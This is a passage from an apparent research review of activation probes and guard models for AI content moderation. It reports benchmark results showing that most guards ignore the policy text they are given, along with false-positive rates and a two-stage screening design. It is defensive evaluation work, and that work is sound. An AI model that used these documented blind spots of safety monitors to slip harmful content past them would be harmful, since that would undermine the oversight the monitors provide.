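Sadhu and colleagues tested whether the verdicts of probes and guard models depend on the rule the moderator is supposed to apply. Their main probe compares the state at the last token of a text with the average states of compliant and non-compliant examples. On cases from 20 regulatory domains, its AUC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from another domain. With the rule but no case, its AUC was 0.563.

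The probe could get the answer without using the rule, because the description of a case usually revealed it. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that pairs each of two rules with each of two cases.

| Rule | Data kept for 30 days | Data kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data within 90 days | Compliant | Violation |
| Keep data for at least 90 days | Violation | Compliant |

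Neither the rule nor the case predicts the label by itself. The test has 200 such sets of four, and random guessing gets all four answers in a set right 6.25% of the time.

| Detector | AUC | Sets with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Existing probes | 0.50–0.54 | 0%–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on this test's data | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0%–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
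| General language model, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The failure of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard is unsurprising because they apply fixed categories and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive it. In a separate test, it correctly identified the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases, but when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct, it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. An operator who rewrites a guard's policy should therefore check that the verdicts change too.

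Only step-by-step reasoning did well, and it was tested on a sample of 40 sets with one model and one prompt. This shows that the task can be solved, but doesn't establish that every reasoning guard can solve it. Ordinary content moderation also depends less on comparing a rule with a number than this task does.

### Better examples and a second stage

Broader training data improves a probe only if it varies in relevant ways. Fomin's probes had an average AUC of 0.912 on datasets not used in training, so wide coverage can produce a useful ranking. But that average may hide large differences between datasets, and the threshold may not transfer. When Sadhu and colleagues reused a threshold on new domains, the false positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%.

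Hard safe examples address the confusion between subject and purpose. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs, their AUC was 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections. The hidden states therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of request. But a classifier based on words alone also reached 0.955 after training on matched pairs, so some of the improvement may come from patterns in how the language models wrote the pairs.

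A larger and more varied reference set helped even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted probes to 3,008 requests in 43 categories, accounting for correlations among the values in the states. With thresholds set on other reference data, these probes caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 12.9% to 25.7% of the harmless ones. On the other three collections, they blocked at most 14.0% of the harmless requests but caught only 56.2% to 90.7% of the harmful ones.

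Developers can also repair guard models that treat refusal wording as safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* reports that suppressing this tendency in a guard largely preserved its accuracy on ordinary responses.

A two-stage system can clear some of the remaining false alarms. Suppose that 0.5% of prompts are harmful, 2% are legitimate prompts on dangerous subjects, and the rest are unrelated. A probe that flags 95%, 85% and 1% of these groups, respectively, sends about 3.2% of all prompts to the second stage. More than half of those are legitimate prompts on dangerous subjects, so the second stage must be able to judge a prompt's purpose. That volume is low enough to use a model that reasons about each case, though Na's comparison showed no gain from reasoning on ordinary moderation.

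To find harmful prompts that the probe misses, an operator can also send a random sample of unflagged conversations to the larger classifier and add the harmful ones it finds to the probe's training data.
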